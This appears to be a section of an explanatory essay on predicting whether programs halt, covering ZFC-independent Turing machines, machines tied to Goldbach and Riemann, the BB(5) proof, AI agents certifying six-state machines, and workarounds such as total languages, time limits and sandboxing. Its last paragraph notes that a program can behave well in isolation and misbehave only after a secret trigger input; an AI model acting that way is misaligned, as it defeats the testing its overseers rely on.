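Even without a time limit, a predictor that must prove its answers will give no answer for some programs. Every program that halts has a proof that it halts, because a record of its run is enough. If every program that never halts also had a proof of that, a predictor could run any program while searching through all possible proofs, and either the run would end or the search would find a proof. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for any sound proof system whose proofs a program can check, there are programs that never halt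 but that the system cannot prove never halt.

### A machine that set theory cannot settle

Most modern mathematics can be derived from a short list of axioms called ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). A program can apply the rules of logic to these axioms in every possible way and halt if it ever derives 0 = 1. It runs forever if and only if ZFC is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, this program runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does.

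Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a Turing machine with this property that has only 7,910 states. Its full description takes 157,819 bits, or about 20 kilobytes. To keep the machine small, they had it search for a counterexample to a statement about graphs instead of programming the axioms of ZFC. According to the logician Harvey Friedman, that statement implies that ZFC is consistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes that nobody has published a proof of Friedman's result.

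Later machines search directly for a contradiction in set theory and are much smaller. The record for the smallest fell from 432 states to 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026. Some of the people involved used ChatGPT to find smaller machines and Claude to write computer-checked proofs about them. Aaronson has conjectured that there is a 20-state machine for which ZFC cannot prove whether it halts.

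A predictor that doesn't have to supply proofs can answer "runs forever" for such a machine and will almost certainly be right. If it must supply a proof, it can add "ZFC is consistent" to its axioms and prove the same answer in one step. But the same problem recurs with a machine that searches for a contradiction in the extended axioms. As with patching a predictor, each addition settles more programs but always leaves others unsettled. A false axiom could also make the checker accept false predictions.

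### Machines tied to famous conjectures

A predictor may also give no answer about a program simply because nobody has found the proof yet. Yedidia and Aaronson built one machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and another that does the same for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The second machine is possible because the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers that a program can check one number at a time. Later versions have 25 and 744 states, respectively.

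The Riemann machine is now known never to halt, because the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is written for the proof checker Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A complete certificate for the machine combines Alpöge's proof with a proof that the machine tests the hypothesis.

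Once a conjecture has been proved, a one-state machine that runs forever can replace the machine that searches for a counterexample, as Yedidia and Aaronson point out about conjectures already proved by 2016. Goldbach's conjecture is still open, so a predictor that requires proofs cannot predict whether its 25-state machine halts.

### Sorting every five-state machine

The largest collection of certified halting predictions covers every Turing machine with five states and two symbols. The aim was to find the most steps that any of them takes before halting when started on a blank tape, which is a value of the busy beaver function.

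Such a machine's table has ten entries with 21 options each, which gives about 16.7 trillion tables. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, needed to examine only 181,385,789 of them. They ran a machine with an empty table until it reached a missing entry, then made a copy for each way of filling it in and continued running each copy. This avoids separately examining tables that differ only in entries the machine never uses. They also kept only one of each set of machines that differ only in the names of their states.

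They passed each machine through a series of *deciders*, three-way predictors that each recognise one kind of behaviour and otherwise return "unknown". Most of these deciders search for a set of configurations that the machine can never leave and in which it cannot halt.

The deciders left 13 machines undecided, and each needed its own proof. One enters an endless repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, too many to reach by simply running it. The computer-checked proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

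The longest halting run is 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that produces it in 1989. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. Hundreds of people, many without academic posts, took part in the bbchallenge project, which announced the proof in July 2024 in *BB(5) = 47,176,870*.

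A contributor known as mxdys wrote the final proof in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The proof establishes once that each decider is correct, then runs the deciders inside Coq, so it does not contain a separate written certificate for each of the 181 million machines. Checking the proof takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq only has to read the theorem and its definitions, which take up 121 lines.

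In his 1983 proof for four states, Brady studied long printouts of the last few machines' runs until he was satisfied that none would ever stop. His readers had no practical way to check this conclusion, although the Coq proof confirms that he was right.

### AI agents and the six-state machines

The six-state machines, which include Antihydra, are much harder. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that 608 machines were still open on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent ones once, and that AI had helped with many of the most recent cases.

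The October 2026 report by Dos Santos and colleagues on their Gemini-based agents shows why a formal check is useful even after perfect test results. The agents first run a machine for five million steps and describe its tape as blocks of repeated symbols. A language model then writes a short Python function that predicts the lengths of the next blocks from the current ones.

For Antihydra, an early version of this function predicts the whole recorded run correctly but has no rule for halting, because the machine never comes close to halting in that run. To find the missing rule, the model uses a tool that starts the machine from a tape the model chooses. Lean then checks that each rule is true of the machine and that the rules cover every configuration they can lead to.

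Besides the 11 newly analysed machines, the agents obtained Lean-checked rules for 14 six-state machines that people had already studied. Each certificate proves only that a machine halts exactly when its rules reach a certain case.

AI has produced certified verdicts on programs in other languages. Dos Santos and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 generated proofs of non-halting for hundreds of programs in FRACTRAN, a language whose programs are lists of fractions. These proofs settled the halting question for all the remaining programs of one size.

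### Other ways to avoid the problem

Some programming languages accept only programs that halt. In Rocq, for example, every recursive function must come with a reason why it ends, which the system checks. Nobody then needs to predict whether a program will halt, but no such language can express every program that always halts. The programs in such a language that turn one whole number into another can be numbered. A program that reads n, runs program number n on n and adds 1 to the result always halts. For every n, its result on n differs from that of program number n, so it is not one of the numbered programs and cannot be written in the language. For a similar reason, the language cannot express its own interpreter.

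Writing programs also becomes harder. Nobody can write the plain Collatz loop in such a language without first proving the conjecture. A programmer can add a maximum number of passes, but then the program may stop before reaching 1. A guarantee that a program halts is also of little practical use if the program could take 10^50 years to do so.

Time limits work in any language and require no proof, but they also stop programs that would have finished. A limit of 47 million steps would cut off the five-state champion just before it halts. For some programs no practical limit is long enough. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that halts only after more steps than a tower of eleven million 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

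A certificate can help the user choose the limit. If LIFT proves that a loop makes at most n² passes, a limit of n² passes will never interrupt a correct run. For most programs there is no such proof, and the user has to weigh the drawbacks of waiting longer against the usefulness of a late answer.

Running a program in isolation, as web browsers do, removes the need to predict whether it will act harmfully. This works even for programs written to defeat predictors, but only if the isolated environment has no exploitable flaws and its designers have correctly listed what to forbid.

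Isolation also makes programs less useful, because many need access to real files or a network. Each permission allows harmful uses as well as legitimate ones. For example, a program that is allowed to send email can send a harmful one, and blocking it requires judging the message. Good behaviour in isolation also does not prove good behaviour later, since a program can misbehave only after receiving a secret input that never arrives during the test.
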